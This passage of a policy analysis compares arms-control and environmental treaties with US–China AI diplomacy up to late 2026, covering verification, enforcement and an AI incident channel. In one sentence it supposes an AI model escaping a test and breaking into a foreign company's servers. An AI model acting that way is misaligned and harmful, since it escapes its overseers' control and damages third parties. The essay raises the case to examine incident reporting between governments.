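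Other states have some leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan and Japan are important suppliers too. All three governments have already restricted exports to China. They are much less likely to punish the United States, because they depend on it for their defence. China could therefore expect a coalition to enforce the agreement against it more readily than against the United States.

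The United States or China would have to enforce an agreement mainly by its own means, and their dispute over rare earths suggests that these are considerable. In October 2025 China announced sweeping new export controls on rare earths. After the two presidents met at the end of that month, China suspended those controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its own export restrictions to many more Chinese firms. Each could evidently hurt the other enough to make it negotiate. But neither was enforcing an agreed rule, and a government under such pressure may offer a concession on another issue instead of complying.

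If one state breaks the agreement, the most dependable penalty is still for the other to resume the race. As in the repeated game, this threat can deter a breach that brings a modest gain. If racing alone could bring a decisive lead, the threat works only if the other state detects the breach and responds within months.

The management school's methods would have to work faster on AI than they did on the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American intelligence found in 1983. The two governments argued about it for years, and Washington eventually refused to sign a new strategic weapons treaty until Moscow corrected the violation. The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar in 1989. Those six years of consultation and pressure did little harm because the radar never came into operation, but a forbidden training run could be over in a few months. Negotiators would need to set a deadline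 of weeks for explaining a suspicious run, and to agree in advance that work on it stops in the meantime.

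## What past agreements between rival states achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements with each other even though they disagreed about property, religion and elections, and each could have destroyed the other. The record of these agreements, and of a few larger treaties that both joined, gives some idea of which of the four answers is right.

### Two navies and a telephone line

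In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The agreement required their ships to keep clear of each other's formations, signal before risky manoeuvres and stop aiming guns and missile launchers at each other in mock attacks. It didn't limit how many ships either side had or where they could sail.

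Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, verification was easy because each crew could see what the other was doing. Naval officers from both sides met every year to review incidents in private. The only penalty for a violation was that the other navy might start breaking the rules too.

American officials reported far fewer dangerous encounters at sea after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, though some still happened. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in a part of the Black Sea that Moscow claimed. The two governments disagreed about when warships may pass through another country's waters, and in 1989 they signed a common interpretation of the law. The 1972 agreement renews automatically every three years unless one side objects, and it remained in force after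 the Soviet Union collapsed.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963. They used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and President Obama used it in 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the American election, according to War on the Rocks.

Similar arrangements between the United States and China have been more fragile. The two countries agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on safety at sea, but in 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane. China suspended the talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. If China treats an AI incident channel the same way, the channel may be closed when the two governments most need it.

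### Limits that new weapons got around

The two governments signed two agreements on nuclear weapons the day after the naval agreement. One of them, SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The Soviet Union kept more launchers, with about 1,600 on land to the United States' 1,054, but the United States had more warheads and bombers, which SALT I didn't limit. Each side counted the other's launchers by satellite and promised not to hide its own.

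Both sides largely kept to the freeze, but it restrained them less than it seemed to. Between 1970 and 1975, the United States replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with new Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each. This added 1,100 warheads without adding a launcher. The Soviet Union then did much the same. SALT I expired in 1977, but both governments continued to observe limits informally until President Reagan abandoned them in 1986. SALT II, the successor treaty, never took effect, because President Carter asked the Senate to stop considering it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

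The second agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against missiles, because if one side built them, the other would want more missiles to overwhelm them. The treaty had no end date and allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each, later reduced to one site. Apart from the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, there were few serious breaches.

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He wanted defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea. Relations with Moscow were unusually good, and Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. Russia's immediate response was to declare that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never taken effect. In 2018 President Putin presented new weapons designed to get past American defences, which he said were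 a response to the American withdrawal.

### A whole class of missiles

In 1985 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* says this declaration helped create the conditions for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side inspected the other's bases and, for 13 years, kept inspectors at one of the other's missile plants.

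Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A government concerned only with relative numbers would have refused those terms, but Moscow also had a good strategic reason to accept them. The American missiles in West Germany could hit the Soviet Union within minutes, while the Soviet missiles that the treaty banned could not reach most of the United States.

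Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew in 2019, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty either, as Scher and colleagues note. American officials also worried about China, which had never been a party. In 2017 an American admiral told Congress that more than 90% of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had joined.

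### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said after 2023 that they were still keeping to the limits, though neither could inspect the other. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the two sides had settled earlier disputes, under START I, through a joint commission.

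The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did too, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, calls a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". China's arsenal had grown from 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The United States and Russia each have about 4,000, so China refuses to negotiate limits with them.

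Six months after the expiry, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and repeated the sentence from 1985. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

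A treaty followed this sentence within about two years in the 1980s, but the governments that repeated it had not scheduled talks in 2026. A common description of a danger may help states reach an agreement, but is not enough. China's refusal also suggests that it would reject a freeze on computing power, since it also has fewer chips than the United States.

### Keeping the bomb from everyone else

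The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to build nuclear weapons. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate on disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites, but it can only report a breach to the Security Council, which decides on sanctions.

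Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that this treaty succeeded where an earlier plan had failed because the superpowers' situation had changed. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international body, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. By the 1960s, each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

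In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason, but so are American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Iran shows how difficult enforcement can be even against a much weaker state. It began secret nuclear work around the late 1990s, and an exiled opposition group, not the IAEA's inspectors, exposed it in 2002. Years of sanctions led to a deal in 2015 under which Iran limited its programme and admitted more inspectors. In 2018 the United States left the deal and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had found that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually stopped complying, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its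 nuclear sites. Other governments may conclude that keeping a deal does not protect them from sanctions.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. Its preamble calls their use "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

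The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it from the start. Wasil and colleagues describe Biopreparat, a secret programme that ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. It produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for use on intercontinental missiles. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after two senior scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

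An attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that a cheater could still hide its work, and they worried that inspections would expose companies' secrets. Coe and Vaynman think this trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets makes arms control rare.

Verification does not guarantee compliance. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand access at 12 hours' notice, but Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons while Russia protected it in the Security Council.

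### Trade bans and money for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members first planned to halve their use of CFCs and later agreed to phase them out. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 richer members set up a fund that has since provided over $4 billion to help them do so.

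The Soviet Union joined the Montreal Protocol before it took effect, and every member of the United Nations now belongs. They have phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this success to scientific agreement on the danger, alternative chemicals, and the transfer of money and technology. The alternatives probably mattered a great deal, because companies could replace CFCs with other products they sold.

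When Russia missed its 1996 deadline under the Montreal Protocol, the other members restricted its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals, and donors helped to pay for closing its factories, which stopped production in 2000. A later breach took scientists about six years to notice, even though the emissions had spread abroad through the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted against illegal production.

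### What the cases have in common

| Agreement | Shared values | Shared interest | Verification | Sanction | Duration | Cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea | Few | No accidental war | Crews see each other | Similar behaviour in return | Since 1972 | None, despite some breaches |
| SALT I | Few | A more predictable arms race | Satellites | Building more launchers | 5 years, then informal limits until 1986 | New warheads, worse relations |
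| ABM Treaty | Few in 1972, more by 2002 | No race between shields and missiles | Satellites | Building more missiles | 30 years | The stronger side wanted defences |
| INF Treaty | Few | Less danger of war in Europe | Inspections until 2001, satellites | Withdrawal | 31 years | Alleged Russian cheating, Chinese missiles |
| New START | Few | Predictable arsenals | Inspections until 2020, satellites | Withdrawal | 15 years | War in Ukraine, China's growing arsenal |
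| NPT | Members of every kind | Few nuclear powers | IAEA inspections | UN sanctions, sometimes force | Since 1970 | Partial: four nuclear states outside it |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Condemnation of the weapon | No germ warfare | None | Complaint to the Security Council | Since 1975 | Secret Soviet programme |
| Montreal Protocol | Members of every kind | Less skin cancer | Reports, air measurements | Trade bans | Since 1989 | None, despite some breaches |

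None of these agreements required the parties to share a broad set of ideals. The agreement with the strongest moral language was the one the Soviet Union broke most thoroughly. The ABM Treaty survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and ended when relations between the United States and Russia were good, which is hard to explain if differences in values destroy agreements.

All four limits on American and Russian nuclear forces have ended, as Rawls's followers would expect of a modus vivendi. But shared values might not have saved those limits. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice, although its closest democratic allies stayed in.

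The way these agreements ended fits realism better. When the United States left the ABM and INF treaties and let New START lapse, it each time cited missiles or warheads in a third country. These reasons may have been partly excuses, but they reveal a weakness in agreements between two states. Barrett's hopeful result for two states would not apply to a deal between the United States and China if another country caught up in AI.

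Institutionalists can point out that these agreements often lasted for decades, and that negotiators reused what they had learned. Later treaties, for example, repeated the 1972 promise not to interfere with satellites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements over 50 years. But experience that makes negotiating easier doesn't help when one side no longer wants a deal. The record also falls short of Habermas's hope that states would come to see themselves as members of a common order. After half a century of agreements, the United States and Russia no longer have any agreed limits on their nuclear weapons.

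Eight chosen cases cannot prove any of these theories. All of them include states with opposed values, so there is no comparison group of like-minded states. Five involve the same two powers, and the list leaves out agreements that rivals never reached and any undiscovered breaches.

### What studies of many treaties found

A larger sample might avoid some of these problems. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed the quantitative research on whether treaties work in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. One of the researchers said in an interview with Nautilus (*Do International Treaties Work?*) that only 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine, and that these covered 53 treaties.

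Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects, but Hoffman and colleagues found no significant benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some effects were even harmful. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with an increase in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

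Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators can choose that seemed to make treaties more effective. These mechanisms let a court, committee or other legal authority impose a specific penalty. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, perhaps because a country that breaks them can quickly lose business. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also tended to do better.

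These results support the enforcement school, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites them in its review of proposals for AI treaties. Under one of these proposals, from Trager and colleagues, a state could be certified only if it restricted trade in AI products with uncertified states. But there are several reasons to be careful with Hoffman and colleagues' results:

- The review included only treaties between more than two countries. It therefore says nothing directly about the Incidents at Sea Agreement, SALT I, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty or New START.
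- An average can hide a success. The weak overall result for environmental treaties is compatible with the Montreal Protocol having worked very well.
- To compare child labour with trade flows, the researchers converted every result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. An effect of 10 percentage points with a standard error of 5 gives a Z of 2, but so does an effect of 1 point with a standard error of 0.5. A high score can therefore mean a large effect or just a precise measurement.
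- The selection problem applies to penalties too, since governments may accept them mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

The researchers' published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included separate analyses by subject, enforcement, number of members and study design. This makes it less likely that they picked convenient results afterwards, but dividing 82 studies so many ways leaves few in some groups.

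The finding on transparency may be compatible with the case for verification, though the two seem to conflict. Transparency probably helps most when somebody who learns of a breach is both able and willing to act. Governments lose nothing by ignoring a report that another government tortures prisoners, but they have a strong reason to respond when an inspection reveals a rival's hidden missiles.

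Hoffman and colleagues also found larger effects in studies that measured them at signature than in studies that measured them later. Poirier and Hoffman think this may be because negotiations themselves influence governments. Von Stein's work on the IMF suggests another explanation, that countries often change their behaviour before they sign.

### How far AI resembles these cases

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The differences they commonly mention are that AI is software with many uses, private companies develop it, it changes quickly, and governments do not agree on its dangers as they did on those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it can show which policies clearly wouldn't work for AI.

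The difference in use matters most for the missile treaties, because the banned missiles had no civilian purpose and the superpowers could destroy thousands of them without harming their economies. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, Dodge and Hochberg say it is a mistake to count and cap AI like a weapon. They see a contest over chips, factories and talent, in which China would gain by slowing everybody else down. Their objection is strong against a cap on AI in general but weaker against a rule on large training runs, because chips can be counted and could still be used for other work. The NPT is a better precedent, because it lets countries run reactors while inspectors check for military use. But it also lets five powers keep nuclear weapons while denying them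 to others, and a similar deal on AI would not by itself restrain the United States or China.

Private companies are less of an obstacle to an AI agreement than they may seem. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments successfully regulated the chemical companies that made CFCs. But those companies could sell substitutes, while an AI company that had to stop training larger models might have nothing as profitable to sell instead. Private development also complicates the comparison with the Incidents at Sea Agreement, because a navy knows when one of its ships has had a collision, but a government may not hear about an AI accident until a company reports it.

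AI is also changing faster than the weapons these treaties covered. The SALT I talks took two and a half years, and by the time they ended, the United States was already deploying missiles with several warheads. A limit on the size of training runs could similarly become outdated if companies learned to get more out of each chip. The Montreal Protocol adapted better to change because its members could tighten the limits as scientists learned more.

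If training needed less computation, more countries and companies could also break a limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calls the level of computation at which a policy stops being effective its "enforcement breaking point". Suppose a forbidden system needs 50,000 chips today and the number halves every year. It would need 6,250 after three years and only 16, the limit on unmonitored chips in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, after about 12. If the number fell by two-thirds every year, it would reach 16 in a little over seven years. These rates are only illustrations, but at either rate, counting large data centres would eventually stop being enough.

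Copying is an even more serious problem. A spy who steals the plans for a missile still needs a factory, but someone who steals a finished AI model can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Limits on training would do little to control a model that had already leaked. Pathogens are the most similar of the weapons in these treaties, because a small sample can be grown into a large stock in an ordinary-looking laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and it failed to detect a programme with 50,000 employees.

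## What states have agreed on AI by December 2026

By early December 2026, the United States and China had promised to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. They had no agreement on AI that set a measurable limit. Larger groups of states had produced a scientific panel, a series of declarations and two more years of talks on autonomous weapons.

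### The first talks and a promise about nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. China's State Council reported that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. According to SecurityWeek, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, while Beijing complained about American restrictions. China-US Focus notes that the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement.

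The two delegations seem to have come for different reasons. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes an American team under the National Security Council and the State Department that treated AI as a problem of security and technology governance. Beijing saw the talks more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had been. The meeting itself could be enough for Beijing's aim, but not for Washington's, which required results. The two sides held no second round while Biden was in office.

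In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' published accounts include this commitment, so it is better documented than anything they have since agreed about military AI. It required little change from the United States, where nuclear policy had required a human "in the loop" since 2022. A president would still formally comply even with only a few minutes to react to an alarm that only a machine can interpret.

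Talks resumed only after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry then confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that both claimed "stability" but meant different things by it, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine. Liu considers this ambiguity useful to both sides.

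According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, trade negotiators on both sides took over most of the coordination on AI, and the dialogue would probably turn towards export controls and the governance of models. The negotiators' role makes bargaining easier because they can offer a tariff cut in return for a promise on safety. MacCarthy and Schonander instead recommended exchanging technical practices without negotiation and keeping export controls off the agenda.

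A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China also wants to limit the agenda to dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems and AI in nuclear command. She favours exchanging incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not accept a place in compliance rules that the United States had defined alone. Her objection, which Habermas would take seriously, is about who writes the rules and does not depend on any view about democracy or human rights.

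### One dialogue with two names

Xi visited Washington for a summit in September 2026. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Bessent had worked with Chinese officials the weekend before on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

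*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. This suggests that officials had negotiated the wording. Each government announces a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese text uses "AI". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term.

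Using the two names is harmless as long as everyone means AI in general, as Trump evidently does. But an official who took "super intelligence" to mean only AI far beyond human ability could decide that a channel for superintelligence incidents did not cover an ordinary chatbot that helped someone attack a power station.

A bigger problem is what counts as an "incident". Berkowitz points out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Suppose an American company's model escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese firm's servers. The US government would have to decide whether a private company's accident counts, whether to call before it knows the cause, and whether to reveal the software flaw that the model used. Chinese hackers could use the flaw elsewhere if they learned of it, but the Chinese firm may not be able to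 protect itself without that information.

These questions were still open in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement in principle to explore a notification mechanism, which is weaker than the September promise to establish a channel. The next round of the dialogue was also due that month. According to The Korea Times, this probably meant the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the round was part of an hour-long conversation that also covered farm exports, Iran and Taiwan.

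### What each government said about Shenzhen

On 19 November, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it. He also said that AI had some bad elements, which needed careful handling (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026). Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

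After meeting Xi, Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this as an agreement, but quotes him saying the two leaders "didn't get into the definition". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he announced "joint guardrails" the next day, again without giving details. His statements are compatible if he objects to rules made by international bodies but not to a deal between two presidents.

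In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the United States and China agree that neither should start a major military operation without human involvement. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems.

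| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology (September) | Super intelligence | AI |
| Next round of the dialogue (September) | By November | In November |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |
| Managing risks (November) | "Joint guardrails", with no definition | More communication and coordination on safety risks |
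| Military use (November) | A human involved in any major operation | AI always under human control, with no military limits named |
| Advanced chips (November) | Bessent defends the new restrictions | Not in the account of the meeting, though two ministries objected separately |

The September accounts differ only in the name and slightly in timing, but the November accounts have much less in common. China may have accepted Bessent's rule in private and preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have presented a general remark about human control as a military commitment. The Straits Times reported shortly after the meeting that the United States had not published its own account. Neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's remarks mention a signed document, so claims that the two countries signed an AI safety pact remain unconfirmed.

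Even if China did accept Bessent's rule, an army could follow it without changing much. A general might approve an operation in the morning and let a thousand drones choose their own targets until evening. This could comply with the rule because a human was involved in launching the operation. An article on Centrum.cz raised the question of whether approving the whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm every strike. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the rule would work or how anyone would monitor it (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

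Bessent also said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The economist Cui Fan, quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), concludes that Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. Bessent sees no conflict between these aims. An incident channel may not create one, but any limit on how powerful new models can be would.

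Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). They were expected to discuss mainly tariffs and the trade truce, which runs out in January.

### The United Nations and the summits

The United States and China agreed easily at the United Nations in 2024. The General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI in July. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution. Neither resolution is binding, and neither called on the two countries to stop doing anything.

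In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise what is known about AI's risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting for governments and others, with its first sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with civilian AI. The panel may inform policy but not prescribe it. Its role resembles that of the scientific assessments behind the Montreal Protocol, but there is no comparable treaty on AI for it to support.

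The United States had turned against the panel by February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed its members. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments, while 117 states voted in favour, including most of the countries that share America's political values. The panel can still give governments a common description of the risks, but the United States is less likely to rely on it.

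A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI. At the Seoul summit in 2024, the most concrete promises came from companies. Sixteen of them, including one from China, said they would define what level of risk was intolerable and would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In Paris in 2025, China signed the main declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi in 2026, all three countries endorsed a declaration of voluntary principles.

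A parallel series of meetings on military AI had worse results. At The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China endorsed a call for responsible use. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the text but China did not. In Spain in February 2026, neither endorsed the text, and only 35 of the 85 countries present did. None of these texts was binding. Support fell as governments moved from general principles towards more practical guidance, although changes of government and worse relations between allies probably mattered too.

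Smaller groups have done more practical work. In November 2024 the United States helped launch a network of government AI safety institutes whose members include Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and the European Union. The institutes have run joint exercises to find out why laboratories get different results when they test the same model. China is not a member and has built its own partnerships, including agreements with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators saw these agreements as a reason for Washington's interest in talks.

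### Two more years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026. In November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening such negotiations. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*.

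The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can stop an agreement. In practice, the objections come from a few military powers. Campaigners blamed mainly Russia, but also the United States, for blocking stronger language. In 2025, both had voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that 164 states supported.

China's position sounds more favourable to a ban because it has called some autonomous weapons unacceptable, but banning those weapons would restrict armies very little. A 2022 Chinese paper lists the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, one of which is that nobody can stop it once it has started, and few armies would want a weapon like that.

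The conference took place in the same month that Bessent announced the understanding on human involvement. Washington was therefore willing to call human control a principle it shared with China while resisting efforts to make it law for everyone. It may have doubted that Russia would comply, or wanted to keep its own options open. In either case, a private understanding was easier to accept because it had no published definition, inspectors or court.

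The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. States did this with landmines in the 1990s, after talks under the same convention had produced weak rules. More than 160 countries eventually joined the resulting ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states began to leave because they feared a Russian attack. They shared the values behind the ban with most of its other European members, but their security had become more important to them.

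### How deep the results are

None of the AI commitments in the table below imposes a binding limit, and none has a verification system or a penalty for violations. The Council of Europe's convention would be binding, but it was not yet in force and China had not joined it.

| Result | Place on the ladder | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, 2024 | Below the first rung | Any decision |
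| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Rung 4, but shallow | Rules for AI that advises the people who decide |
| US–China AI dialogue, 2026 | Below rung 2 | A promise to exchange testing methods |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | Rung 1, once it operates | A definition of an incident, and evidence of use |
| Understanding on military AI, 2026 | Rung 4, depth unknown | A published text and Chinese confirmation |
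| "Joint guardrails", 2026 | No rung yet | Any content |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Below rung 2 | American support, and any duty to act on the findings |
| Summit declarations | Mostly below the first rung | Specific duties for states |
| Network of safety institutes | Rung 2, with some work towards rung 3 | China, and any duty to accept test results |
| Autonomous weapons talks | An attempt at rung 4 | Agreement to negotiate binding limits |

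No government has agreed with a rival to make its companies' AI models pass common tests before release, and no two governments have agreed to limit the training of models. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that success would depend on whether the leaders' agreements became working arrangements, so that presidents did not have to intervene in every dispute. The US–China agreements have barely begun to become such arrangements.

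### Which of the four answers the record supports

One would expect roughly this pattern between the United States and China under any of the four answers. Habermas thought officials could handle technical matters before governments settled the political ones. Institutionalists expect rivals to start where cheating gains little, and realists expect them to accept only what does not change the balance of power. People who stress shared values expect vague wording that each side can interpret in its own way.

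Suppose someone is undecided between the institutionalists and the realists, and thinks that shallow agreements had a 90% chance of appearing if the institutionalists are right and 80% if the realists are. Once the agreements appear, the chance that the institutionalists are right should rise from 50% to only

0.9/(0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

A limit on training, verified by inspection, would be much stronger evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of states signing one was 20% if the institutionalist view is right and 2% if the realist view is right. Signing one would then raise the probability of the institutionalist view from 50% to 91%. The failure to sign one lowers it only to about 45%, because even institutionalists did not think a signing was likely so soon. A few years of cautious diplomacy should therefore not change anyone's mind very much.

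How states have voted and signed counts against the idea that shared values decide which states will accept common rules. On autonomous weapons, the United States sided with Russia against Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand. In Paris, China signed the same declaration as France, while the United States and Britain refused. A state's expected gains from military AI explain the weapons dispute better than its political system does, which supports the realist view. Those gains explain the Paris split less well, because the declaration would hardly have restrained anyone.

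The safety institutes are the best evidence for the importance of shared values. Most members of their network are democracies, and they have got further with joint testing than the United States and China have. But many are also American allies that already exchange military secrets, and few have a frontier AI company to protect. A realist would expect them to cooperate for those reasons. A similar testing programme between the United States and a democracy that seriously competes with it in AI would help separate the two explanations.

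Trump's change of tone between September and November fits the interest-based theory somewhat better than the others. He went from wanting to leave AI where it was to wanting joint guardrails, because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ notes that he was under pressure from growing technology outages at home, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. American and Chinese values had not moved closer, and the United States still had the lead, so he had probably just become more worried about the technology. But the guardrails had no content, and his government had just tightened its restrictions on chips.

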